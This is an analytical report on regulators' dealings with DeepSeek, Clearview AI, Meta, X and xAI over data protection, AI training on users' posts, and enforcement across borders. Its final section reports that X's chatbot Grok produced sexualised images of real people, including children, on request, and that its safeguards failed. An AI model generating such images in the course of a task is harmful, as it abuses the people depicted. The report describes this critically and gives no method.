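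### Berlin asks Apple and Google to remove the app

On 6 May 2025, the Berlin data protection commissioner gave DeepSeek three options: remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending data outside the EU. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

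App stores are an attractive target for a regulator in this position. Two companies control most of the market, they can remove an app in one country without affecting others, and both have subsidiaries in Ireland that EU authorities can reach. But a notice under Article 16 only requires a platform to review it and decide what to do. If the platform leaves up content whose illegality is clear without detailed legal analysis, it may become liable for that content. The Berlin complaint required detailed analysis, so Apple and Google could probably keep the app at little legal risk. They did not remove it, and it was still available in Germany in January 2026.

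The complaint may also have had a legal flaw. The commissioner accused DeepSeek of breaking the GDPR's rules on transferring data to other countries. Christakis and Raj point to guidance from the European Data Protection Board, under which a company outside the EU does not make a "transfer" when it collects data directly from users in the EU. On that reading, the transfer rules do not apply when a German types a question into DeepSeek's app, though the GDPR's requirements on security and transparency still do. The objection seems weaker where DeepSeek passes the data on to a separate company, as it did with Volcano in Korea, and the commissioner mentioned Chinese data processors.

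Even a successful notice would have stopped only new downloads from the two stores. In both Italy and South Korea, DeepSeek took the app down itself, and the website stayed open.

### Why DeepSeek cooperated with some regulators

DeepSeek had told the Garante it was not in the Italian market, but it later made binding promises to Italy's competition authority about how it would treat Italian consumers. In June 2025 the authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a separate case over whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. It closed the case around the turn of the year, without a fine, after DeepSeek promised to make those warnings clearer.

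Christakis and Raj offer three explanations for the contrast between Europe and South Korea. First, the PIPC had a record of tough enforcement. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it had ordered the deletion of a model in a case against the payment company Kakao Pay, citing an illegal transfer of data to China. Second, Korean law requires foreign companies with a local business unit to make that unit their representative, whereas the GDPR lets them hire an outside firm. Third, South Korea may have been a more valuable market for DeepSeek than any single European country.

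The first two explanations are not very convincing. Kakao Pay is a Korean company, and the PIPC had no obvious way to force a developer in Hangzhou to delete a model. South Korea strengthened its rule on representatives only in April 2025, after DeepSeek had named one. The market explanation is plausible but hard to test.

Timing probably explains some of the difference. DeepSeek had fewer than 200 employees and was dealing with attacks on its servers when the Garante's questions arrived, in the week it became world famous. By mid-February its attitude had softened in Europe too, since it published its European privacy terms the day before the Korean pause, but the Garante had already banned it. The Garante's order also did not list any steps that would end the ban, whereas the regulator had given OpenAI nine conditions.

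The difficulty of complying seems to explain more. The PIPC wanted DeepSeek to offer an opt-out, improve its privacy policy and stop sending prompts to one supplier. It did not require DeepSeek to move its servers out of China. The Greek authority wanted a representative, and the Italian competition authority wanted clearer warnings. A small company could do any of these in weeks. The Berlin commissioner's demand was much harder to meet. DeepSeek would have had to leave the German app stores, build a service that kept data out of China, or show that Germans' data was as safe there as in the EU. It could hardly show that, because the commissioner objected partly to the Chinese authorities' extensive rights of access.

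But cost cannot be the whole explanation. The training opt-out that DeepSeek built for South Korea in March 2025 was still missing from its European terms that December, although extending it would presumably have cost little. DeepSeek seems to have done roughly what each regulator pressed for, as long as it cost little, and not much more.

DeepSeek can't plausibly deny jurisdiction in China, where the internet regulator was investigating it and another developer, Moonshot, in September 2026. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported the investigation, citing people with knowledge of the matter. Anthropic had alleged in a report on 10 September that both companies were routing sensitive user data to its Claude models.

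## Clearview AI: refusing foreign regulators and fighting over jurisdiction

Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to police forces, has also told European regulators that their privacy law does not apply to it. Its position is easier to defend than DeepSeek's, because Clearview says it has no customers or offices in the EU, while DeepSeek had users in Europe. But Clearview has photographs of millions of people who live in the EU. Four EU authorities have fined it a total of €90.5 million, and there is no public record that it has paid any of this. In Britain it went to court instead, and four and a half years after the regulator there fined it, it was still disputing whether the regulator had any power over it.

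### How the face search works

The French data protection authority, known as the CNIL, fined Clearview in its *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022). According to the decision, Clearview's software goes through publicly accessible web pages and copies every image that contains a face, including children's faces. The images come from social networks, employers' staff pages, blogs and online videos.

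The software turns each face into a biometric template, a set of numbers specific to that face. When a customer uploads a photograph of an unknown person, the system looks for stored faces with similar templates and returns the matching pictures, along with the address of the page where each one appeared. This is often enough to find the person's name or social media account.

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb says Clearview AI operated largely unnoticed until the *New York Times* revealed its practices in 2020. Regulators in several countries then began asking questions.

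### Leaving Canada and keeping the photographs

Four Canadian privacy authorities, one federal and three provincial (Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta), investigated Clearview together. Soon after they began, the company agreed to leave the Canadian market. It ended its trial accounts and in July 2020 cut off its last Canadian subscriber, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to PG Daily News' *Clearview AI's practices represented unlawful mass surveillance of Canadians, says privacy commissioner* (2021).

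The authorities carried on anyway and published their findings in February 2021, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021). They concluded that Clearview had broken federal and provincial privacy law, and recommended that it stop offering the service in Canada, stop collecting images of people there, and delete the images and templates it already had.

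Clearview disputed the findings. In a reply of 25 May 2021, which the British Columbia commissioner, OIPC BC, quotes in a later order, the company pointed out that it had already stopped serving Canadian clients. That satisfied the first recommendation, but Clearview showed no willingness to follow the other two. In December 2021 the three provincial authorities turned the recommendations into binding orders, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Clearview AI ordered to comply with recommendations to stop collecting, sharing images* (2021). The federal commissioner had no such power and would have had to apply to a court.

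Clearview gave up one police customer and some trial users when it left Canada, whereas deleting Canadians' faces would have damaged the product it sold everywhere else. Its departure ended searches by Canadian police, but American officers could still look up Canadians' faces.

### What France asked and what it received

The CNIL opened its inquiry after people complained that they could not get Clearview to show them their data or delete it. On 27 October 2020 it sent a questionnaire. It wanted to know how the company processed data, which organisations in France and the rest of the EU used the service or had used it, and what had happened in two of the complaints. Clearview replied a month later, but only "very partially", according to the CNIL, and it did not say what legal basis it had for its work. After that it stopped answering:

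- 26 November 2021: the CNIL ordered Clearview to comply with the GDPR within two months. The company did not reply.
- 3 March and 4 April 2022: the CNIL sent two reminders, also without result.
- 14 July 2022: the CNIL's investigator sent Clearview his report on the alleged violations. It filed no defence.
- 13 October 2022: the CNIL held a hearing, and nobody came for Clearview.
- 17 October 2022: the CNIL imposed a fine of €20 million. It ordered the company to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and to delete what it had, with a penalty of €100,000 a day if it had not done so after two months.

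The CNIL found against Clearview despite its silence. It based its description of the system on information from other European authorities, public sources and complainants, and it also read the company's privacy policy. One complainant's file showed that she had received her search results only after seven letters and more than four months. The CNIL didn't need an answer from Clearview on the legal basis, because the burden of proof lay with the company, as it had with OpenAI in Italy.

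The CNIL asked for Clearview's turnover but never learned it, and had to rely on press reports that valued the company at €130 million in early 2021. This probably made little difference to the fine. The GDPR's ceiling rises above €20 million only for companies with a turnover of more than €500 million, so Clearview almost certainly received the maximum. The CNIL also found that Clearview had broken its duty to cooperate, but a company already facing the maximum fine has little to lose by ignoring further letters.

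After the fine, Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, replied that his company had no customers or offices in France and was not covered by EU privacy law, Fortune (2024) reported. In April 2023 the CNIL added a penalty of €5.2 million, equal to 52 days at the full daily rate. The CNIL's notice, republished by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) as *Facial recognition* (2023), says the penalty was imposed because Clearview had sent no proof that it had obeyed the order. SecurityWeek's *France Punishes Clearview AI For Failing To Pay Fine* instead described it as a punishment for not paying.

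### The Dutch fine

Clearview told the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), that it served only intelligence and investigative services outside the EU. The AP's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, replied that this was "bad enough."

The AP decided on 16 May 2024 to fine Clearview €30.5 million, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), and announced the fine that September. It found that Clearview had no legal basis for processing biometric data. The company had also failed to appoint an EU representative, according to an EDPB summary. The AP issued four orders to end the violations, backed by further penalties of up to €5.1 million.

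Under Dutch procedure, a company must file an objection with the data protection authority before it can appeal. Clearview filed none and so lost the right to contest the fine, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. In a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, Clearview called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process" and unenforceable. The due process complaint is weak because Clearview didn't use the procedure open to it, but its claim about enforcement has held up so far.

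### What the authorities have collected

Italy and Greece had each fined Clearview €20 million earlier in 2022, according to Vumetric's *Clearview AI gets third €20 million fine for illegal data collection* (2022). Authorities rarely announce whether a company has paid, so the evidence on payment is incomplete. Computable's *AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning* (2024) reported in September 2024 that the French and Greek fines were unpaid. The only evidence on payment of the Dutch fine is an August 2025 update to Werner's *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection* (2024), which says that Clearview had not paid and that the additional penalty was accruing.

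| Country | Fine | Later penalty | Paid, as far as is known | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million (March 2022) | None known | No record of payment | Clearview did not challenge it |
| Greece | €20 million (July 2022) | None known | Nothing by September 2024 | Clearview did not challenge it |
| France | €20 million (October 2022) | €5.2 million (April 2023) | Nothing by September 2024 | Clearview did not challenge it |
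| Netherlands | €30.5 million (May 2024) | Up to €5.1 million | Nothing by mid-2025 | Final, since Clearview filed no objection |
| United Kingdom | £7,552,800 (May 2022) | None | Nothing; the fine is under appeal | Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026 |

The four EU fines and the two later penalties add up to as much as €100.8 million. noyb says the EU authorities have not found a way to enforce the fines or the bans.

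### The British fine and the 2023 ruling

Clearview appealed in Britain, though it ignored the appeals available to it in the EU. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, fined it in May 2022 and ordered it to delete data on people in the UK. Clifford Chance's *The reach of GDPR and the breadth of behavioural monitoring* (2025) gives the exact amount of the fine. On appeal, Clearview argued that the ICO had no jurisdiction and that its findings were wrong. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator, considered the question of jurisdiction first, so no British tribunal has yet ruled on whether Clearview broke the law.

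11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the tribunal split jurisdiction into two questions. Territorial scope concerns whether the law reaches a company in another country, and material scope concerns whether it covers that kind of activity. On 17 October 2023 the tribunal decided that Clearview was within the law's territorial scope but outside its material scope, so it overturned the fine. DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) reports that the tribunal held that the GDPR did not cover Clearview's processing because its customers were all law enforcement and national security bodies outside the UK and the EU, or contractors to them.

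The ICO appealed, and on 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal restored its jurisdiction.

### Whether a face search monitors behaviour

Unlike DeepSeek, Clearview does not offer a service to people in Europe, so regulators rely on the GDPR's other test for foreign companies, which is whether their data processing is "related to" monitoring people's behaviour in the EU. British law has the same test for people in the UK.

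Clearview told the Court of Appeal in October 2026 that its technology does not monitor behaviour (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). This argument has some merit, because a police officer may search once to identify someone and never look at that person again. Under the EDPB's guidelines, which the CNIL quotes, collecting personal data online also does not automatically count as monitoring. It depends on the company's purpose and any later analysis or profiling.

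The regulators reply that the search result is itself a profile. It combines someone's pictures with the pages they came from, which can reveal where the person works, whom they know and what they do at weekends. The CNIL added that posting a photograph is a form of behaviour, and that a customer can track changes in a person's life by repeating a search.

The Upper Tribunal went further. According to the official summary of its ruling, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), using software to collect, sort and store data can count as monitoring even if no human watches anyone, provided the aim is that somebody may later use the data to profile people. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* reports that the judges pointed to "behaviourally rich" pictures of people, for example drinking, smoking or attending a sports event.

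The judges also reasoned, more narrowly, that even if Clearview monitors nobody, its customers do, and its database is so closely connected with their monitoring that its own processing is "related to" it. The First-tier Tribunal had reached the same view in 2023. This ground seems safer for the ICO than the broad definition of monitoring, which could be hard to limit because many companies store pictures that somebody else might use for profiling. That definition would not obviously cover a developer that scrapes photographs to train an image generator, since that developer has no plan to profile anyone.

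### Whether foreign police customers put the company out of reach

The GDPR does not apply to activities "outside the scope of Union law", and the British version keeps this exception. Clearview argued that the exception covers it because its work overlaps with that of its customers, who perform functions that only a state can perform. It said that interference by a British regulator would violate comity, the principle that states respect each other's sovereign acts.

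The Upper Tribunal adopted neither side's reading of the exception. It held that the phrase covers only activities that EU member states have kept under their own control rather than giving the Union power over them. On that reading, a private company does not qualify for the exception by selling to police forces abroad.

This result seems more sensible than the 2023 ruling, which would have let a company collect the faces of everyone in Britain without being subject to British privacy law, as long as it sold them only to foreign governments. But Clearview's argument has some merit. If the ICO can make it delete British faces, a British regulator can deprive American police of a tool that is lawful in the United States.

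The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026, and no judgment seems to have followed by early December. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three grounds of appeal as Privacy International describes them. The charity supports the ICO in the case, so its account is partisan. Clearview disputes that it monitors behaviour, that its processing is related to its customers' monitoring, and that the law covers services to foreign states. To succeed, it must win the first point and at least one of the others. Privacy International argues that the appeal fails if the judges find that Clearview itself monitors people, because the company does not claim a state's immunity for its own activities.

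If Clearview loses, it won't owe the fine immediately, because the case would return to a new First-tier Tribunal. That tribunal would then consider what the company did with the photographs.

It is unclear why Clearview fights in Britain but nowhere in the EU. It told the Court of Appeal that a deletion order could end its business, perhaps because it cannot tell from a face which country the person lives in. But France also ordered deletion, and Clearview ignored the order and stayed in business.

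### Reaching a company with nothing to seize

An authority usually collects an unpaid fine from the company's bank accounts or property in the authority's own country. Clearview says it has no place of business in the EU, and US courts have traditionally refused to collect fines for foreign governments. A bigger fine or a better investigation would not change this.

Regulators can reach Clearview's local customers more easily than the company itself. The AP warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview would break the law and could bring them penalties, and the Canadian federal commissioner investigated the police force that had subscribed. Such measures can stop Clearview from selling in a country, but they do not stop it from collecting images of faces there. Canadian regulators reported in 2021 that its database held more than three billion images. By October 2025 Clearview claimed more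 than 60 billion, according to noyb.

Clearview has behaved differently in the United States, where courts can seize its assets. In June 2024 it settled privacy lawsuits in Illinois without admitting liability, in a deal that lawyers thought could be worth more than $50 million, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court threw out that settlement in July 2026. The American claimants may therefore have to wait as well, but for a reason unrelated to jurisdiction.

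### Directors and prosecutors

When the AP announced its fine, it said it would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's managers personally liable. Wolfsen said directors are liable if they know the company is violating the GDPR, have the authority to stop it, and fail to do so. The managers' knowledge should be easy to prove, since Clearview had already received several fines and commented on them in public. Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024) reports that the AP was considering this step in case the fines proved impossible to collect.

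A fine on a director who lives and keeps his money in the United States would be as hard to collect as a fine on the company. It would matter more to someone who travels to Europe, owns property there or hopes to work for a company that does business there. More than two years later, the AP has not announced a result.

In May 2023, Austria's data protection authority found that Clearview had acted illegally and told it to delete one complainant's data and appoint an EU representative. The authority imposed no fine and no general ban, according to IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing*. A lawyer at noyb objected that the decision seemed to make Clearview's processing illegal only for people who complained.

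Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reported that noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers on 28 October 2025. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties to its fines, and section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act does so for some violations. Prosecutors can act against individuals and use EU-wide criminal procedures, and a conviction could lead to prison.

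But a complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and they do not appear to have announced a decision. Even with an arrest warrant, managers would mainly be at risk if they came to Europe. To have one extradited from the United States, Austria would normally have to show that the conduct was a serious crime there too, which would be difficult because Clearview sells its searches to American police.

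## Meta and X: two answers to regulators over training on users' posts

In the summer of 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked Meta and X to stop using Europeans' public posts to train AI. The DPC is the lead regulator in both companies' European cases because their EU headquarters are in Ireland. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had not started and agreed to wait. X had been using posts to train its chatbot Grok since May and refused, so the DPC took the company to the Irish High Court, where X agreed to stop at the first hearing.

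Meta went ahead with training eleven months later than planned, with clearer notices and an easier way to object. X deleted the posts but was not required to change any model it had already trained on them. By early December 2026, the DPC had announced no decision on whether that training was lawful.

### Meta waits

Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it planned to train its large language model on public content shared by adults in Europe. Like OpenAI in Italy, it relied on legitimate interest rather than consent, so anyone who objected had to fill in a form. The privacy group noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries. Silicon Republic reported that the plan was due to take effect on 26 June, but Meta paused it on 14 June.

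The Data Protection Commission welcomed Meta's decision to pause in *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), a three-sentence statement from that day. It mentioned "intensive engagement" but did not make clear whose idea the pause was. According to the commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Meta had agreed to the commission's request. Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO, confirmed in its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) that it had made the same request. Meta complied but called the outcome a step backwards for European innovation.

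The Data Protection Commission (DPC) made its request through what it calls supervision. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this as a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which the regulator tries to influence a product before launch. Much of the DPC's contact with large technology companies takes this form. It counted 352 such engagements in 2025, 200 of which it started itself.

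Meta faced no penalty for turning down a request of this kind, but it knew that enforcement could follow, since the DPC had fined it €1.2 billion in May 2023 over transfers of data to the United States. Waiting also caused Meta fairly little disruption, because it had no model trained on these posts that it would have to withdraw.

### X refuses and the DPC goes to court

X had also been corresponding with the DPC about its plans. In those letters it confirmed that it had started using the posts in early to mid May, and the DPC told the High Court that this made the case urgent, according to RTÉ's *Social media platform X to pause using European user data*. At first, users who objected had to make their accounts private or contact the company. X added a dedicated opt-out in mid-July, but admitted to the DPC that a "technical mistake" had kept it from reaching everyone immediately. The regulator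 asked X to stop processing the posts and to delay the next version of Grok, expected in August, but X did neither.

The DPC then used section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit a company's use of personal data when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. The DPC had not opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training and did not need to finish one first. It had to persuade a judge, whereas Italy's Garante had halted ChatGPT in 2023 with an order from its own president. According to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024), the DPC had never used the power before, and no other lead authority had taken such action.

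At the hearing on 8 August, X's lawyers asked for more time to answer a complex case. Ms Justice Leonie Reynolds was reluctant to adjourn while the training continued. She relied on X's own account of the late and incomplete opt-out, and said she would need an undertaking from X first. X promised to stop processing the data by 10:30 the next morning. Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm, noted that the judge did not appear to have made any order.

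The DPC got a halt within days of going to court, largely because of information X had supplied in its letters. Without the start date and the admission about the opt-out, the DPC would have had a weaker case for urgency.

X called the orders the DPC wanted "draconian" and said they could stop it from running its service in Europe. It had a point about the orders, which were much broader than the undertaking. The DPC had asked the court to cover any machine learning or other AI system that X used, and a social network normally needs such systems to rank posts and catch spam.

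X's other main argument fits less well with its refusal to stop. Its lawyer said X had used less than 0.001% of European users' public posts, or fewer than 10,000 in every billion. If X needed so few, it could presumably have given them up in July without losing much. The figure was also hard for an outsider to check, and what companies tell the DPC can be wrong. In a separate inquiry, TikTok told the DPC that it did not store European users' data in China, then admitted in April 2025 that it had stored some there.

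The two companies' responses do not reliably show their attitudes to regulators, because X had more to lose by agreeing to stop. Meta only had to postpone a plan, whereas X had already used the data and had to interrupt training and perhaps hold back a product.

### What the undertaking left out

The case returned to court on 4 September 2024. X made its promise permanent, and the DPC agreed to end the proceedings. The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024) reported that X had agreed to delete, and not process, European users' data that it had intended for Grok between 7 May and 1 August 2024. X's lawyer said the company had already deleted the data. X denied throughout that it had broken the GDPR, and the court did not have to decide whether it had.

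The terms of the undertaking did not clearly stop X from training on posts it gathered after 1 August. X had said in August that people in the EU could control the use of their data "with a simple privacy setting", which suggests it expected to keep training on the posts of users who did not opt out. noyb, which had filed complaints against X in several countries, asked for a full investigation. It also warned that nobody knew what had happened to European data X had already fed into its systems, Fortune (2024) reported.

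Deleting posts from a company's servers does not remove their influence from a model, because each post slightly changes the model's weights during training and those changes remain. The dependable way to undo them is to retrain the model without the posts, which can be very expensive. *X suspends personal data training of AI chatbot Grok*, an article by the law firm RPC, points out that X had to delete the data but not the models trained on it, and calls this a potential loophole. Marco Scialdone, an Italian lawyer and academic, had asked the DPC to close it through "algorithmic disgorgement", which would require X to retrain or delete the model.

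It was unclear which model the case concerned. The judge thought X was using the posts for Grok 1, while the DPC was worried about the next version. xAI, the company that develops Grok, released Grok 2 on 13 August, five days after X gave its first undertaking. Lomas (2024) reported in *X agrees to pause use of EU users' data for AI training* that the DPC declined to give further details of that undertaking. The defendant was X's Irish subsidiary, which controlled the posts, but xAI was a separate American company at the time, so an order to delete a model might have needed a different defendant.

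The DPC seems to have put speed first. It stopped X's use of that batch of data in the summer of 2024, whereas a trial over the models could have taken much longer. As a result, other developers learned nothing about whether they could keep a model trained on data they should not have used.

### The European board's opinion

On the day the case ended, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI training in general. The Data Protection Commission (2024) said it wanted agreement on when a model involves personal data and how authorities should assess a developer's legal basis. The Board issued its opinion in December 2024 but did not rule on X or Meta.

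According to the opinion, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data by asking it questions, using any means they might reasonably try. Authorities must judge this case by case. Developers can rely on legitimate interest if they need the data, and authorities should consider what people could reasonably expect and any safeguards, such as an opt-out.

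The Board also considered models trained unlawfully, and distinguished three situations:

- The model still contains personal data and the same company uses it. The authority must decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too.
- The model still contains personal data and another company deploys it. That company should have made an appropriate check on how the developer trained it.
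- The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, and the earlier violation does not make its later use unlawful.

An authority that finds a violation can fine the developer or restrict its use of data. It can also order the developer to delete the unlawfully used part of the dataset or, if that is not possible, the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. So the DPC could in principle order X to take steps that the undertaking did not require.

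That looks difficult in practice. X could argue that Grok is anonymous, or that destroying a whole model over a tiny fraction of its training data would be disproportionate. Delay weakens the remedy further. xAI published Grok 2's weights in August 2025, so regulators can't reach the copies people have downloaded, as with DeepSeek's models.

### Meta returns in May 2025

After the opinion, Meta sent the DPC revised documents and set 27 May 2025 as its new starting date. The regulator reviewed the plan, consulted other European authorities and made recommendations. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what Meta changed:

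- It notified users in both 2024 and 2025 and gave them more time to respond.
- It made the objection form easier to use, put it in the apps and kept it open for more than a year.
- It told people how to make all their old public posts private, which would keep them out of training.
- It updated its measures to remove identifying details, filter the training data and filter the model's output.
- It revised its risk assessments and its case for relying on legitimate interest.

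Most of these changes helped people find out about the training and opt out of it. Noyb had wanted Meta to ask for consent, but Meta did not have to, and it could still use adults' public posts by default. When LinkedIn brought the DPC a similar plan in 2025, it made a bigger concession on the data itself, agreeing to use fewer kinds of personal data from a shorter period.

The DPC was careful not to endorse the result, writing in its annual report that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the data. Meta got permission in practice, but it has no protection if the DPC later changes its mind.

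The DPC also required a report on how well the safeguards work. In May 2025 it expected to receive it that October. In its annual report, published in June 2026, the DPC wrote that the safeguards report was due once Meta had completed a training run with European data. The DPC was therefore still waiting for its main evidence on the safeguards, and the timing now depended on Meta.

A German consumer group, the Verbraucherzentrale in North Rhine-Westphalia, tried to stop the training before it began. On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused its request for an injunction. The judges provisionally found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no milder way of pursuing it that would work as well. They gave weight to Meta's plans to use only public posts, remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and let people object. They also noted that their view agreed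 with the DPC's decision not to intervene.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner had begun his own urgent procedure against Meta, but dropped it after the Cologne ruling to support a common European approach. The ruling settled only the request for an injunction. Still, Meta had spent a year answering the DPC's concerns, and those answers became much of its defence in court. Meta's pause delayed the training by eleven months and probably made it easier to defend.

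### Brazil: caution or pressure?

Meta had a harder time in Brazil, where its new privacy policy had already taken effect on 26 June 2024. On 2 July the national data protection authority, the ANPD, suspended the part that allowed Meta to train AI on users' data and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day Meta failed to comply. The ANPD doubted that legitimate interest was a suitable legal basis, and objected that Meta had explained the change poorly, made it hard to opt out and failed to protect children's data.

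Meta asked the authority to reconsider. On 10 July the ANPD refused but gave the company a little longer to prove that it had complied. A week later Meta switched off the generative AI features it already offered in Brazil, such as a tool for making stickers in WhatsApp, and said it would keep them off while it talked to the ANPD.

Some evidence suggests that Meta was being cautious. It had to prove that it was no longer training on Brazilians' data, and the features collected new prompts from users every day. Switching them off was a simple way to show that none of these prompts were being used to train a model. The timing also fits, since Meta withdrew the features around the end of the extra period.

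But the ANPD had suspended training and had not told Meta to withdraw any product. Meta could have kept the sticker tool running without saving the prompts for training. It later did something similar in Europe, where it launched the Meta AI assistant in March 2025, two months before it began training on Europeans' posts. The daily fine was also tiny for a company of Meta's size.

Meta's conduct elsewhere also suggests that it was trying to put pressure on regulators. It said the Brazilian order would delay the benefits of AI for people in Brazil, much as it had said about Europe in June. In the week of the withdrawal, it told the news site Axios that it would keep its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, out of the EU because of unpredictable regulation. Later in July it launched Meta AI in Argentina, Mexico and several other Latin American countries, but not in Brazil.

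Pressure on the regulator seems the better explanation, mainly because Meta gave up more than the order required and told the public what Brazilians would miss. But no public document shows Meta's motive, and withdrawing a sticker tool gave it little leverage.

The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August after Meta presented a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form, and open it to people without accounts. It also agreed not to train on data from users under 18 until the ANPD finished its case. In return, it could train on adults' data without asking for consent. Meta AI launched in Brazil in October.

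The ANPD took two months to get roughly the same kinds of changes that the DPC got in almost a year. The comparison slightly favors Brazil, because the DPC spent part of that year getting other European authorities to agree on the law. But the ANPD's binding order, which carried a daily fine, also gave Meta a reason to negotiate quickly that it didn't have in Europe.

### The inquiry into Grok's training

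The DPC opened a formal inquiry into X on 11 April 2025 to determine whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train the Grok models, and whether it had been open about doing so (Data Protection Commission, 2025). These are largely the questions the court case had left undecided seven months earlier.

X answered several rounds of questions, but the DPC was still gathering information at the end of 2025. By early December 2026, about 20 months after opening the inquiry, the DPC had not announced a decision. It had opened another inquiry in February 2026, into sexualised images made with Grok.

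A finding against X might not bring quick changes. The DPC must first send a draft to the other European authorities concerned, and X could then appeal. In April 2025, the DPC fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to bring its data transfers to China into line with the law. An Irish judge then suspended the orders until the courts had heard TikTok's appeal.

The DPC has continued to get results through requests. In November 2026 it asked X to stop training models on information about other people that X's AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relayed a report by Politico. There was no sign of a court case this time. X may have complied because the DPC had shown in 2024 that it was willing to sue. It may also have found this training harder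 to defend, since the people concerned had not posted the material publicly.

On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several unnamed companies had dropped plans to train on private messages that their AI agents could read. It said that such training does not comply with the GDPR. The DPC reached that view after a few weeks of talks, and the companies changed their plans before they had trained on the messages. The legality of X's use of public posts is less clear, and the DPC is trying to settle it more than two years after the training took place.

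## Grok's image tool in 2026: many regulators asking at once

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed. Within seven weeks, at least eight authorities had questioned X or its owner xAI, ordered X to keep documents, or blocked the tool. X restricted Grok twice in the first half of January, before most of the formal investigations had begun. By early December, neither Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, nor the European Commission had announced whether X had broken the law.

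### How the images spread

xAI built Grok as a general chatbot. X then embedded a version in the social network, which gave it a far larger audience, as the law firm CMS explains in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to remove the clothes, and Grok posted the result where others could see it. Another law firm, Simmons & Simmons, in *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, describes a novelty that turned into a "deluge" of such images in late 2025.

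Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample. She also cites a press report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

Outsiders could study Grok's output without X's help, but only xAI could explain why its safeguards had failed. The research group AI Forensics, for example, analysed 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

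X's first public response put the responsibility on its users and left the tool unchanged. In early January, it warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported.

### Eight authorities and what they demanded

| Authority | Demand and power used | Deadline | Response of X or xAI | State in December 2026 |
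|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris prosecutors | 2 January: added the images to an existing criminal inquiry. 3 February: search and summonses | Interviews on 20 April | X denied wrongdoing; Elon Musk stayed away | With investigating judges since May |
| India's IT ministry | 2 January: notice under the Information Technology Act | 72 hours, later extended to 7 January | X replied; officials said it later admitted mistakes, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted over 600 accounts | No public outcome known |
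| Malaysia's communications regulator | 3 and 8 January: notices to X and xAI. 11 January: block on Grok | Not published | Replies on 7 and 9 January relied mainly on users reporting bad images | Access restored on 23 January |
| Ofcom | 5 January: urgent request. 12 January: investigation under the Online Safety Act | 9 January for the first reply | X met the deadline; xAI replied the same day | Open, with no provisional finding announced |
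| European Commission | 8 January: order to preserve documents. 26 January: investigation under the Digital Services Act | Documents to be kept until the end of 2026 | X had answered an earlier request for information | Open |
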